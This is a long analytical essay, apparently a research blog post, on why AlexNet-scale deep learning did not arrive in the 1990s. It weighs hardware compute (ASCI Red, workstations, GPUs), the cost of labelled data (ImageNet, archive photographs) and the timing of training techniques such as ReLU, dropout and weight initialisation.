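ASCI Red reached this speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a huge set of linear equations, and few useful programs came close. *The Performance of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer* (Henry, Fay and colleagues, 1998) explains why. Each chip had a peak of 200 million FLOP/s, but it ran at only 4 or 5 million on a simple loop that multiplied two lists of a million numbers. Every multiplication in that loop needs new numbers from main memory, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for them. One of Sandia's main programs, a simulator of shock waves, ran at about 17 million FLOP/s per chip. If AlexNet had also run at about a tenth of the Linpack speed, training would have taken two months.

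Slow memory should have limited AlexNet less than it did the shock-wave program. Nearly all of AlexNet's work can be arranged as multiplying large tables of numbers, in which the chip fetches a number once and uses it many times. Henry and colleagues got 345 million of a possible 400 million FLOP/s from each pair of chips on this kind of work, but they had to write the code in assembly language. On a similar test, ordinary compiled code ran half as fast.

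Dividing the work among thousands of chips would have been harder. AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 images, so its training took about 840,000 steps. To finish in six days, ASCI Red would have had to complete each step in 0.6 seconds. The 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes, but each pair of chips had only 128 megabytes of memory and could send about 300 megabytes per second. Sending one full set of weight changes from one pair to another would have taken 0.8 seconds, longer than the time available for the whole step.

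The simplest way to divide the work is to give each of the 128 images to its own pair of chips. But this would have left almost all of the 4,500 pairs idle, and training would have taken more than four months even at the top speed for matrix multiplication.

A good programmer could have done better by dividing the dense layers among the pairs and giving every pair a copy of the convolutional layers, whose weights take up only 9 megabytes. But OpenAI reports that even from 2014 to 2016, large training runs used only 10 to 100 graphics chips, and that diminishing returns limited the value of using more. So two months on ASCI Red isn't a pessimistic estimate, because it assumes that the team in 1997 was very good at parallel programming.

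### 300 years on a workstation

Neural network researchers in the 1990s mostly had workstations. A single Pentium Pro averaged between 34 and 48 million FLOP/s on a standard set of scientific loops, a speed Henry and colleagues describe as similar to that of other high-end workstations. At 50 million FLOP/s, training AlexNet would have taken 10¹⁰ seconds, or 317 years. Hand-written matrix code might have cut this to about 140 years.

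Computers were much slower a few years earlier. In 1989, LeCun's group trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes, which took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. Karpathy, an AI researcher who rebuilt the network in 2022, calculated that it used 64,000 multiply-adds per image and was shown an image 167,693 times during training. The total is about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the workstation was doing only about 250,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken more than 60,000 years.

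The table compares AlexNet with some earlier networks and with the transformer. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's database. ALVINN, the driving network, isn't in the database, so its figure comes from its training details. The figure for the zip-code network comes from Karpathy's count.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 50 million FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 9 minutes |
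| Zip-code network | 1989 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 21 minutes |
| ALVINN (five hidden units) | about 1991 | 3 × 10⁸ | 6 seconds |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 4 days |
| LSTM | 1997 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 7 days |
| LeNet-5 (document reader) | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 16 hours |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 300 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4,700 years |

Epoch AI's database lists 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP for training the zip-code network, 23 times Karpathy's count. The network went through its training images 23 times, so the database figure probably includes that factor twice.

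All the networks from before 2000 could have been trained in about a week or less on a good workstation of the mid-1990s. AlexNet needed 15,000 times as much computation as the largest of them. Researchers seem to have chosen networks that would finish training in a few days on the machines they had, and slightly longer training runs would not have been enough for AlexNet.

### The trend and the jump

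*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports the training compute of 123 important machine learning systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. After 2010, it doubled about every six months.

Their trend line reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by 2010, and AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much. That is about 11 doublings. If training compute had kept growing at the old rate, a typical important system would have reached AlexNet's level in about 2030. So AlexNet arrived about 18 years ahead of the trend. (The line before 2010 rests on only 19 systems, so this is a rough estimate.)

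Most of the faster growth in training compute after 2010 came from higher spending rather than better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that spending on the final training run roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022. Compute grew a little more than fourfold a year, so compute per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year. People could have increased their spending earlier if they had believed it would work.

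### One run is not a research programme

These sums leave out the earlier experiments, because researchers rarely report how much computing those used, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. But AlexNet clearly took many attempts. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse. They also compared the full network with a smaller one on a single chip, and used separate test images to choose four settings for one processing step.

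If this sort of work requires 50 full-size runs, ASCI Red would have needed 290 days for them at its Linpack speed. At a tenth of that speed, it would have needed nearly eight years, about as long as Sandia kept the machine in service.

Researchers can save computation by testing their ideas on small networks first. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested the ReLU on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and found that a four-layer network learned six times faster with it than with the older S-shaped function. Epoch AI estimates that training another Toronto network on CIFAR-10 that year, 2012, took 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That would have taken nearly three years on a mid-1990s workstation, so a researcher of that period couldn't have run even these small tests.

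*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, a ratio known as a compute-equivalent gain. With the 2019 methods, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. ASCI Red could have done that in three hours at its Linpack speed, and one workstation in seven years. Twenty workstations could have finished in a little over four months if they had shared the work perfectly.

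With the methods of 2019, a well-equipped university department could just about have trained a network as good as AlexNet in the late 1990s. This is the strongest hardware argument for an early success, but it depends heavily on the department already knowing those methods. Researchers found the improvements during seven years of experiments on much faster machines, partly by having programs search through many possible designs. OpenAI estimates that a single search of this kind in 2016 trained 12,800 networks and used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train AlexNet 4,000 times.

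### Who could get the time?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that the largest supercomputers of the time were within a factor of 100 of the power of the human brain. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them for calculations that nothing else could do.

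ASCI Red fits this description. The shock-wave program sometimes ran for about 150 hours on just under half of the machine, so a six-day run was not unusual. However, Henry and colleagues write that the queues were usually full, and even this program had only a few limited runs on the whole machine. A neural network for naming photographs would have had to compete with nuclear weapons work for computer time.

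Moravec also argued that AI researchers had been short of computing power for decades. Computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. The price of a 1-MIPS machine fell from millions of dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 for a VAX in the early 1980s and $1,000 for a PC in 1990. AI funding had declined and the number of research groups had grown, so the field used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones. Power per program then grew to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

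Epoch AI's figures for learning programs support Moravec's claim that computing power was flat better than they support a steady trend. The perceptron of 1960 used 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP, and no later system with an estimate in the database used more until NETtalk in 1987. Researchers had no good way to train larger networks before 1986, so they had no use for longer runs. Slow machines probably weren't the reason, since the VAX that ran NETtalk at about 120,000 FLOP/s could have matched the perceptron's whole training in under two hours. Moravec's argument works much better for the years after backpropagation, when the largest runs grew about 600-fold in five years.

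OpenAI concludes instead from similar data that the periods of low interest in AI had little effect on how much computing learning systems used. This is hard to accept for the 1970s, because a straight line through a few scattered points can easily hide a gap of ten or twenty years.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anybody. If it was the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had a fast machine, but some had Connection Machines, the parallel computers from DARPA's table.

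Moravec's answer about the Connection Machine was convincing because he had used one. In 1992 he tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot program on 4,096 of its processors, but they spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He found it easier to borrow a few dozen workstations for several weeks over the holidays, and said that many others did the same.

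Moravec's case against concentrating the money was less convincing. He calculated that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would put the recipients about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still come out well ahead. Moravec then argued instead that ten researchers with supercomputers couldn't do enough trial and error, because discoveries depend partly on luck and so require enough people trying.

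AlexNet came from a tiny group, so a few people with the right idea and enough computing power could make the breakthrough. But a funder choosing ten AI researchers to support in 1998 probably wouldn't have picked anyone working on neural networks.

Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also emphasised speed, measured in logical inferences per second, and that little came of it. His example is a good reason not to treat computing power as sufficient, but it doesn't show that a network like AlexNet could have been trained with less.

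### The year a lab could afford it

Moravec's estimate of seven years is a useful guide to how much time a lab can gain by spending more. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every year, a lab that spends 100 times as much reaches a given level of power less than seven years earlier. If it doubles every 18 months, the lab reaches that level ten years earlier.

Suppose a lab can spend $50,000 on machines for one project and is willing to wait a month for each run. To train AlexNet, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. In 1997, $50,000 would have bought about 20 PCs with the same chip as ASCI Red, at roughly $2,500 each. At 50 million FLOP/s each, they would have reached a total of 10⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200 times too slow. Closing that gap takes between seven and eight doublings of the computing speed that $50,000 buys. At one doubling a year, the lab could have afforded to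 train AlexNet in about 2005, and at one every 18 months, in about 2009.

A project with $1 million could have bought 400 such PCs in 1997, which together would have been only about ten times too slow to train AlexNet in a month. A project with the same budget could have done it by some time between 2000 and 2002, if somebody had worked out how to divide the training among hundreds of machines. A million dollars is a lot for a university laboratory but not for a government. DARPA had approved $33 million for its trial programme on neural networks in 1988.

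Graphics chips made the run much cheaper and avoided most of the difficulty of dividing the work. In late 2006 Nvidia released a chip that cost about $600 and had a peak speed of roughly 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and in 2007 it released software that made such chips much easier to program for purposes other than graphics. Running at a third of their peak speed, four of them would have trained AlexNet in about 13 days. Four were needed mainly for their memory; graphics-chip memory also limited AlexNet's size in 2012. Fifty runs would have taken most of two years on one set of four chips, or seven months on three sets, with the chips costing less than $10,000 in total.

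By 2007, large companies had enough computing power without graphics chips. Epoch AI lists two language models that Google published that year, which worked by counting sequences of words and used 400 and 1,500 machines. It estimates that training them took 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, both more than AlexNet took. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI sometimes counts whole-number operations for older models, and counting words is much easier to divide among machines than training a network. Still, Google was willing to use this much computing power on a learning problem if it expected the method to work.

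An ordinary lab could have afforded the computing for AlexNet about five years before the Toronto lab trained it. The chips that Toronto used went on sale in November 2010 for about $500 each. A pair cost about $1,000 and ran about as fast as ASCI Red had on Linpack. A lack of data explains part of the delay, because the contest that supplied AlexNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs began only in 2010.

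## Were there enough data before the web?

There were not enough labelled photographs before the web. When ASCI Red became the fastest computer in the world in 1997, nobody had a set anything like the one AlexNet learned from. A government could have paid for one, though, and speech researchers already had hundreds of hours of labelled recordings.

### From 7,291 digits to a million photographs

| Collection | Year | Labelled examples |
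|---|---|---|
| Zip-code digits | 1989 | 7,291 for training |
| TIMIT speech | 1990 | 6,300 spoken sentences |
| MNIST digits | 1998 | 60,000 for training |
| Caltech-101 photographs | 2003 | 9,146 |
| PASCAL VOC photographs | 2010 | 19,737 |
| ImageNet contest photographs | 2010 | 1,461,406 |

The last two figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The new ImageNet contest had 74 times as many photographs as PASCAL VOC, the established European contest.

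Image collections hardly grew between 1989 and 2003. LeCun's group had 9,298 digits in 1989, including those it kept for testing, and Caltech-101 was slightly smaller 14 years later. More digits would have helped even the 1989 network, since Karpathy's reconstruction of it improved when he gave it about seven times as many. Researchers usually trained on only 15 to 30 of Caltech-101's photographs per category. Learning from few examples was a respected goal at the time, and Fei-Fei Li, who helped make Caltech-101 as a doctoral student, had published on the problem herself.

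### How ImageNet was made

Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She wanted 500 to 1,000 photographs for most of the nouns in English. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe the method:

1. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms and arranges them in a tree. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, and so on up to mammal.
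2. It sent the names to several image search engines, with extra words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate pictures per category, most of them wrong.
3. People looked at pages of candidates and clicked on the right ones.

The third step was the bottleneck. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives the sum for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, if three people check every picture at two pictures per second:

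40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or 19 years

That is 19 years of work without sleep, or 83 years at 2,000 hours a year. The team first tried using undergraduates, then considered letting software choose the pictures. The problem with software, as Li and Deng (2017) explain in *Where have we been?*, is that a collection made by machine can only be as good as the best programs of its time.

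In the summer of 2008 the ImageNet team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers in 167 countries.

Workers made mistakes, and some categories were harder than others. So the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures from each category, and used the results to calculate how much to trust later votes. A picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97% likely to be correct if the category was "cat", but only 83% likely if it was "Burmese cat", so Burmese cats needed more votes. When other people checked a sample of 80 categories, 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly.

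The labelling cost can be estimated from a later project. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes relabelling the contest's training photographs in December 2021, which took two weeks and cost $20,304 in wages plus $4,061 in fees to Amazon. A typical worker checked 480 pictures in nine minutes. But three quarters of those pictures already belonged to the right category, while Li's team started with about 160 million unsorted candidates. At the same speed, checking each candidate three times would take 150,000 hours. That would cost $300,000 at $2 an hour, roughly the median Mechanical Turk wage that *Block Annotation* (2020) reports, or $1.5 million at the 2021 rate of $10 an hour. The lower figure is easier to believe, since Understanding AI quotes Li's recollection that her lab spent those two years "on the knife-edge of our finances".

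### A million photographs in 1995

WordNet existed in 1995, but image search engines and Mechanical Turk didn't. A team building a labeled image dataset would have had to scan prints and negatives and have the labelers work in an office.

The photographs were available. *Gates Company Buys Photo Collection Used In Textbook Publishing* (West, 1995) reports that the Bettmann Archive had more than 16 million pictures when Bill Gates's company Corbis bought it in October 1995. An article from about 1996, *picture this*, puts the price at $6 million, or 37 cents a picture.

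Scanning would have been the main expense. *The Costs of Digital Imaging Projects* (Puglia, 1999) puts the commercial price of one scan from film at $2. Archives spent much more, averaging $7.60 to digitise a photograph, or $19.30 including cataloguing, preparation and checks. The $2 price is the better guide because AlexNet used photographs reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, which didn't require archive-quality scans.

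Labelling would have been cheaper than scanning, though slower than it was for ImageNet. With no search engine to sort the pictures first, workers would have had to name what was in each one instead of just confirming it. *Neglected Free Lunch* reports 36 seconds per picture for a similar task, marking which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph. At that speed, having three people label each of a million photographs would have taken 30,000 hours of work and cost $300,000 at $10 an hour.

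| Cost of a million labelled photographs | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Buying the pictures at the Bettmann price | $0.4 million |
| Scanning at $2 each | $2 million |
| Labelling, three people per picture | $0.3 million |
| Total | $2.7 million |

Choosing the pictures and managing the project would have brought the total to at least $3 million. Archive-quality work would have cost about $20 million. Understanding AI says that collecting the images before Google and Mechanical Turk would have been "hugely expensive", which is true for a university laboratory. But $3 million is less than a tenth of what DARPA approved for its neural network trial in 1988, and DARPA had already paid for TIMIT. Corbis was scanning and cataloguing about 40,000 pictures a month around 1996. At that rate, a million pictures would have taken about 25 months.

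Finding the right pictures would have been harder. ImageNet had 147 categories of dog. A news archive has plenty of pictures of Marilyn Monroe but probably very few of Welsh corgis, and somebody would have had to go through the prints by hand. Corbis (2002) reports that its staff had looked at 1.3 million Bettmann pictures and digitised 225,000 of them. A collection from the 1990s would therefore probably have had fewer categories, perhaps a hundred common objects with 10,000 photographs each. A set like that might have been enough to show what a large network could do, though this is speculative.

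By about 2004 the web had removed most of the cost of collecting labelled photographs. Google had an image search engine, and the ESP game, which went online in October 2003, got people to label pictures for free by showing two strangers the same picture and giving them points when they typed the same word. Players eventually produced tens of millions of labels, but Deng and colleagues write that only 60,000 of the pictures were public. The labels also tended to be general words, such as "bird" instead of "sparrow". Still, a small laboratory could have collected a million labelled photographs about five years before ImageNet, and by then the computing was becoming affordable too.

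### Few people wanted the data

A few months into the project, a mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far". She applied for federal grants and got none. Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, said that prestige came from building models and that most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). The 2009 conference gave ImageNet a poster presentation instead of a talk.

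Jia Deng, the first author of the 2009 paper, recalls that many computer scientists were interested in large collections for searching the internet, but that using them to build artificial intelligence was "a very bold hypothesis". The paper opens with the prospect of better ways to index and find pictures.

Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who worked on computer systems, backed Fei-Fei Li's (no relation) project when few others did, and Deng was his student. Without Kai Li, there might have been no ImageNet in 2009. By then, anyone with an internet connection could find the photographs and hire the workers, but few people believed a huge collection was worth making.

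### Data without deep networks

The doubters had some evidence, because the methods most of them used gained little from ImageNet. In 2010 Li's team tested support vector machines and nearest-neighbour methods, which give a new picture the label of the most similar stored ones. With 10,000 categories and about 4.5 million training pictures, the best method labelled 6.4% of pictures correctly. That was better than the 0.01% from random guessing and better than the team had expected, but it was no use for naming objects. Training the most demanding method would have taken a single processor six years.

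Support vector machines also won the first two ImageNet contests, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. AlexNet then cut the error rate sharply on essentially the same kind of data, so a million photographs in 1995 would not have been enough without a large network to train on them.

Deep networks also needed large datasets. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University trained a network much like AlexNet on Caltech-101 alone, with 30 photographs per category. It classified 46.5% of the test images correctly, while the best established method classified about 84% correctly. When they instead used a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on the same Caltech photographs, accuracy rose to 86.5%.

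This network had the modern activation function and ran on a modern graphics chip, but it still lost badly on the small collection. A vision researcher who had AlexNet's code in 2004 and tried it on the standard benchmark would therefore have had good reason to discard it. Small benchmarks held neural networks back because they gave the networks too little to learn from and made rival methods look better than they would have on a larger test.

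### Where data were plentiful

Some fields had large amounts of data long before the web. Banks had records of millions of card payments, and in 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, which used a neural network to screen payments for fraud. But a deep network could add little, because the amount, time and shop in a payment record each mean something on their own, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing until a network combines it with others. Decision trees still do very well on tables of this kind. Share prices were plentiful too, but they are mostly noise. Patterns in them also tend to disappear once traders exploit them, so twenty years of prices are much less than twice as useful as ten.

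A game program like TD-Gammon can generate unlimited data by playing against itself, but every game takes computing. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely this way in 2017, used about 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, by OpenAI's estimate. Unlimited data therefore helped little in Go while computing was so expensive.

Speech recordings are the best evidence that a lack of data was not always the obstacle. For TIMIT, 630 people each read ten sentences aloud, about five hours of speech, and specialists marked where each sound began and ended. Speech programs cut recordings into slices a hundredth of a second long, so TIMIT had nearly two million labelled slices, more than there were photographs in the ImageNet contest. The slices were much less useful than two million photographs, because neighbouring slices are nearly identical and there were only 630 voices.

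But by 1993 researchers also had Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations that came to about 300 hours. In 2011 a team at Microsoft trained a deep network on it and made about a third fewer errors in recognising words than the established method. The recordings had been available for nearly twenty years. The network had about 45 million weights, and 300 hours contain about 108 million slices, so a single pass through the recordings took:

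6 × 45 million × 108 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

A good workstation of the mid-1990s would have needed 19 years for that one pass.

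## Were the missing ideas simple enough to have been found sooner?

The ideas were simple. Several take a line or two of code, and early versions of some had been published by the late 1980s. It was harder to see that they mattered, because most of them do little for networks as small as those of the 1990s.

### The 1989 network with 33 years of improvements

Karpathy's rebuilt zip-code network is the best evidence of how much modern ideas could have improved an old network. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the original, a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters that took 16-by-16-pixel images as input. After 23 passes through 7,291 training digits, it misclassified 102 of 2,007 test digits (5%).

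Karpathy believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from the later MNIST collection to the same size and drew the same number of them at random. His rebuilt network got 4.09% of these wrong. He then added modern methods one after another, keeping each as he went on to the next:

| Change | Training passes | Test digits wrong | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
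| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

The 1989 network's error was the squared difference between each output and its target. Cross-entropy instead penalizes the network for giving the right digit a low probability, so a confident mistake produces a strong correction. AdamW is a version of Adam that also keeps the weights small. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step, which stops units from relying on particular other units. Karpathy found that ReLUs alone made no substantial difference to the original network, so he credits dropout with most of the improvement from the last step.

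Together these changes removed about 60% of the errors without making the network any bigger. Training took nearly four times as long, so the three-day run of 1989 would have taken almost twelve days. More data helped less, with an error of 2.74% using 50,000 digits and the 1989 methods. Adding the modern methods lowered it to 1.25%. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Normalising the weights didn't help, and a tiny transformer did worse than the convolutional network. He concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

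This is evidence that ideas were missing, but the gain would have been smaller on the original digits, which survive. *zip info*, a note describing the files, calls a test error of 2.5% excellent. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and colleagues reported that the program that cut the zip codes into separate digits had mangled about 2% of the test set. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues blamed bad cutting for about half of their next network's mistakes and wrong labels for another quarter. A time traveller with today's ideas would probably have reduced the error from 5% to about 3%.

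The largest single gain came from shifting the images, and LeCun's group soon thought of something similar. By 1995 it was training LeNet 5, a network with 60,000 parameters, on digits that a program had randomly shifted, rotated, stretched and slanted. LeNet 5 got 0.9% of the MNIST test digits wrong, and three smaller networks combined got 0.7% wrong. (Pomerleau had been shifting road images for his driving network since about 1991.) LeCun and colleagues wrote that five years earlier they had not considered a network like LeNet 5, because training it would have required several months and more data than they had.

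The group also went in the wrong direction around 1990 by trying to use as few parameters as possible. The network that followed the 1989 one had only 2,578. But in 1995 the group also tested a plain network with 123,300 weights, twice the number of training digits. By the thinking of the time, it should have memorised those digits and failed on new ones, but it got only 1.6% of new digits wrong. The group called this "somewhat of a mystery". The most important missing idea may have been that networks can be much too big for their data and still work well, and nobody could have discovered this without training big networks.

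### When each idea begins to matter

| Idea | First appearance | First clear proof of value | Where it begins to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 1987–88 | 1988, on toy problems | Any size |
| Rectified units (ReLU) | 1969 | 2010 | No gain in the 1989 network; six times faster learning in a four-layer network of 2012 |
| Better starting weights | 1989 | 2010 | Beyond about eight convolutional layers |
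| Shortcut connections | By the mid-1990s | 2015 | Between 18 and 34 layers |
| Normalisation | By 1998 for inputs, 2015 for hidden layers | 2015 | Large networks with many layers |
| Dropout | 2012 | 2012 | Big layers and too few examples |

Only dropout was new in 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima used rectified units in a vision network in 1969, but *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) cites a 2010 paper for them.

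Starting weights show most clearly why depth matters. Suppose each unit adds up n inputs, and the random starting weights have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. In a network of ReLUs, each layer then multiplies the size of the signal by s × √(n/2). The signal neither grows nor shrinks if

s = √(2/n)

Half a page of algebra that any physicist could have done in 1986 gives the right value of s, the standard deviation of a network's initial weights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) gives the values for a network with ten convolutional layers, which fall from 0.059 in the narrow layers to 0.021 in the wide ones. AlexNet used 0.01. With that value, each layer of the ten-layer network shrinks the signal by a factor of two to six, and the error signal becomes 17,000 times too small on its way back from the tenth layer to the second. In a network with two or three layers,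 the loss is mild, and a larger step size can make up for it.

A slightly different rule from 2010, which ignores the ReLU, was good enough for a long time. Kaiming He and colleagues found that it gave the same accuracy as their own rule at 14 layers and still worked at 22, but training stalled at 30. LeCun's group may even have had the right rule in 1989. The formula in their paper is hard to read, but Karpathy thinks it spreads the starting weights evenly between −2.4/√n and 2.4/√n. That would make their standard deviation 1.39/√n, which is almost the same as in He's rule, which gives √(2/n), or 1.41/√n.

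A shortcut connection adds the input of a few layers to their output, so the layers only have to learn the difference. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared ImageNet networks with and without shortcuts. At 18 layers, the error was 27.88% with shortcuts and 27.94% without. At 34 layers, it was 25.03% with shortcuts and 28.54% without, so adding layers had made the plain network worse.

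Each 34-layer run took up to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would have taken ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, 38 days at its Linpack speed. The same researchers also saw plain networks get worse with depth on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, where experiments need much less compute. But the deeper network in that comparison had 56 layers, and nobody in 1997 had a reason to build one that deep.

Normalisation rescales the inputs of each unit so that, across a small batch of examples, they average zero and have a standard deviation of one. Ioffe and Szegedy used it to match the accuracy of the best ImageNet network of the time in a fourteenth of the training steps.

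*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements to language models into compute-independent ones, which help equally at every size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little until the network is large. By that definition, shortcuts are compute-dependent.

Researchers also had more than one way to solve the same problem. Normalisation makes the old S-shaped units usable in deep networks, so it can partly replace the ReLU. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), researchers trained 10,000-layer networks in 2018 with carefully chosen starting weights and no special design. Once networks were deep enough to need such solutions, researchers found several within a few years. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a review, already describes four rules for starting weights. This suggests the ideas weren't very hard to find for people who could see the problem.

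Individual ideas are also worth less than their fame suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed later improvements from small language models and measured how much more training compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements had a compute-equivalent gain of less than two, which is less than 18 months of Moore's law. All of them together, including the transformer, gave 7.9 at that size. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. (The transformer's own advantage does grow with size.)

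### Plain backpropagation on a fast chip

If computing was the limit, the methods of the 1980s should work very well on a fast enough machine. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues tested this in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They wondered whether anyone had simply trained a very big ordinary network on MNIST, and asked, "Why is there no literature on this?"

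Cireşan and colleagues' networks used no convolution, pretraining, dropout or ReLUs. The best had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. Before every pass, a program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training digits, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. After 114.5 hours of training on a graphics chip, the best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, or 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, from a convolutional network with pretraining. They call their result significantly better, which overstates a difference of four digits, but matching the record with such old methods was still remarkable.

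By their estimate, the chip trained networks 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of 2010, and processors in the 1990s were at least 20 times slower again:

114.5 hours × 40 × 20 = 91,600 hours, or about ten years

At 6 FLOP each, the more than 10¹⁵ weight updates reported would have taken a workstation running at 50 million FLOP/s about four years, which is longer than anyone in the 1990s would have waited.

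Every part of Cireşan's recipe was in print by 1998, except the method of distorting the digits, which dates from 2003. This makes it the clearest evidence that computing power was the limit. It also supports LeCun's later view that pretraining was unnecessary, but Raschka's *Why did it take so long for deep networks to be invented?* names pretraining as one of the two main reasons for the leap. One of Cireşan's networks had nine hidden layers, enough for the error signal to fade badly according to the usual account, yet it got only 0.44% of the digits wrong.

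Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Schmidhuber, a co-author, also attributed the result mainly to computing power in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013).

A smaller network would have been more realistic in 1995. The smallest of the five networks had 1.3 million weights and reached 0.49% error after 23.4 hours of training, equivalent to about two years on a 1990s processor. That would have beaten the 0.7% that LeCun's group reached in 1995.

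cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, a recent re-run, goes smaller still. It has two hidden layers and 535,818 weights, and makes 15 passes through the distorted digits, which takes about 80 seconds on a laptop. It got 1.17% wrong, while the same network without distortions got between 2.0% and 2.2% wrong. The training takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, or 16 hours on a mid-1990s workstation, plus the time to distort the images. So LeCun's group could easily have done this in 1995, but 1.17% would have been worse than several results it already had. At a size that people could afford, the simple method was ordinary. It became the best method only at a size they couldn't afford.

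Digits are an easy case, though, because they are small and centred, so a network can recognise them without convolution. A photograph at the size AlexNet used has about 150,000 inputs, and connecting all of them to a first layer of 2,500 units would take 375 million weights. Large, fully connected networks weren't a practical way to recognise photographs even in 2012. AlexNet instead relied on convolution, an idea from the 1980s.

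### The argument from simplicity

The argument for an avoidable delay is that the missing ideas were simple. The ReLU takes one line of code, dropout takes two, and the rule for setting initial weights needs only school algebra. Thousands of people worked on neural networks around 1990, and any of them could have tried these ideas on a small network in a few days. If nobody did, then on this view the field was too small, too discouraged or focused on the wrong ideas, and better funding or a more welcoming attitude to the research would have fixed that.

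However, the recipe looks simple because researchers have already discarded the methods that didn't work. Karpathy started with a short list of methods that 33 years of experiments had shown to be useful, while a researcher in 1989 would have had a long list of plausible ones, most of them useless.

Suppose the list has 20 changes on it and each run takes three days. Trying each change separately takes 60 days, which is feasible. But in Karpathy's experiment, cross-entropy raised the number of wrong digits from 82 to 87, and the ReLU did almost nothing alone, so a sensible researcher would have crossed both off the list. Testing every combination of five changes would require 15,504 runs, which would take 127 years.

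The small test set made this worse. LeCun and colleagues wrote that they became uncomfortable once their networks made only about 60 mistakes on the postal digits, because chance could easily account for a difference of several digits. Many small improvements would have been impossible to distinguish from chance.

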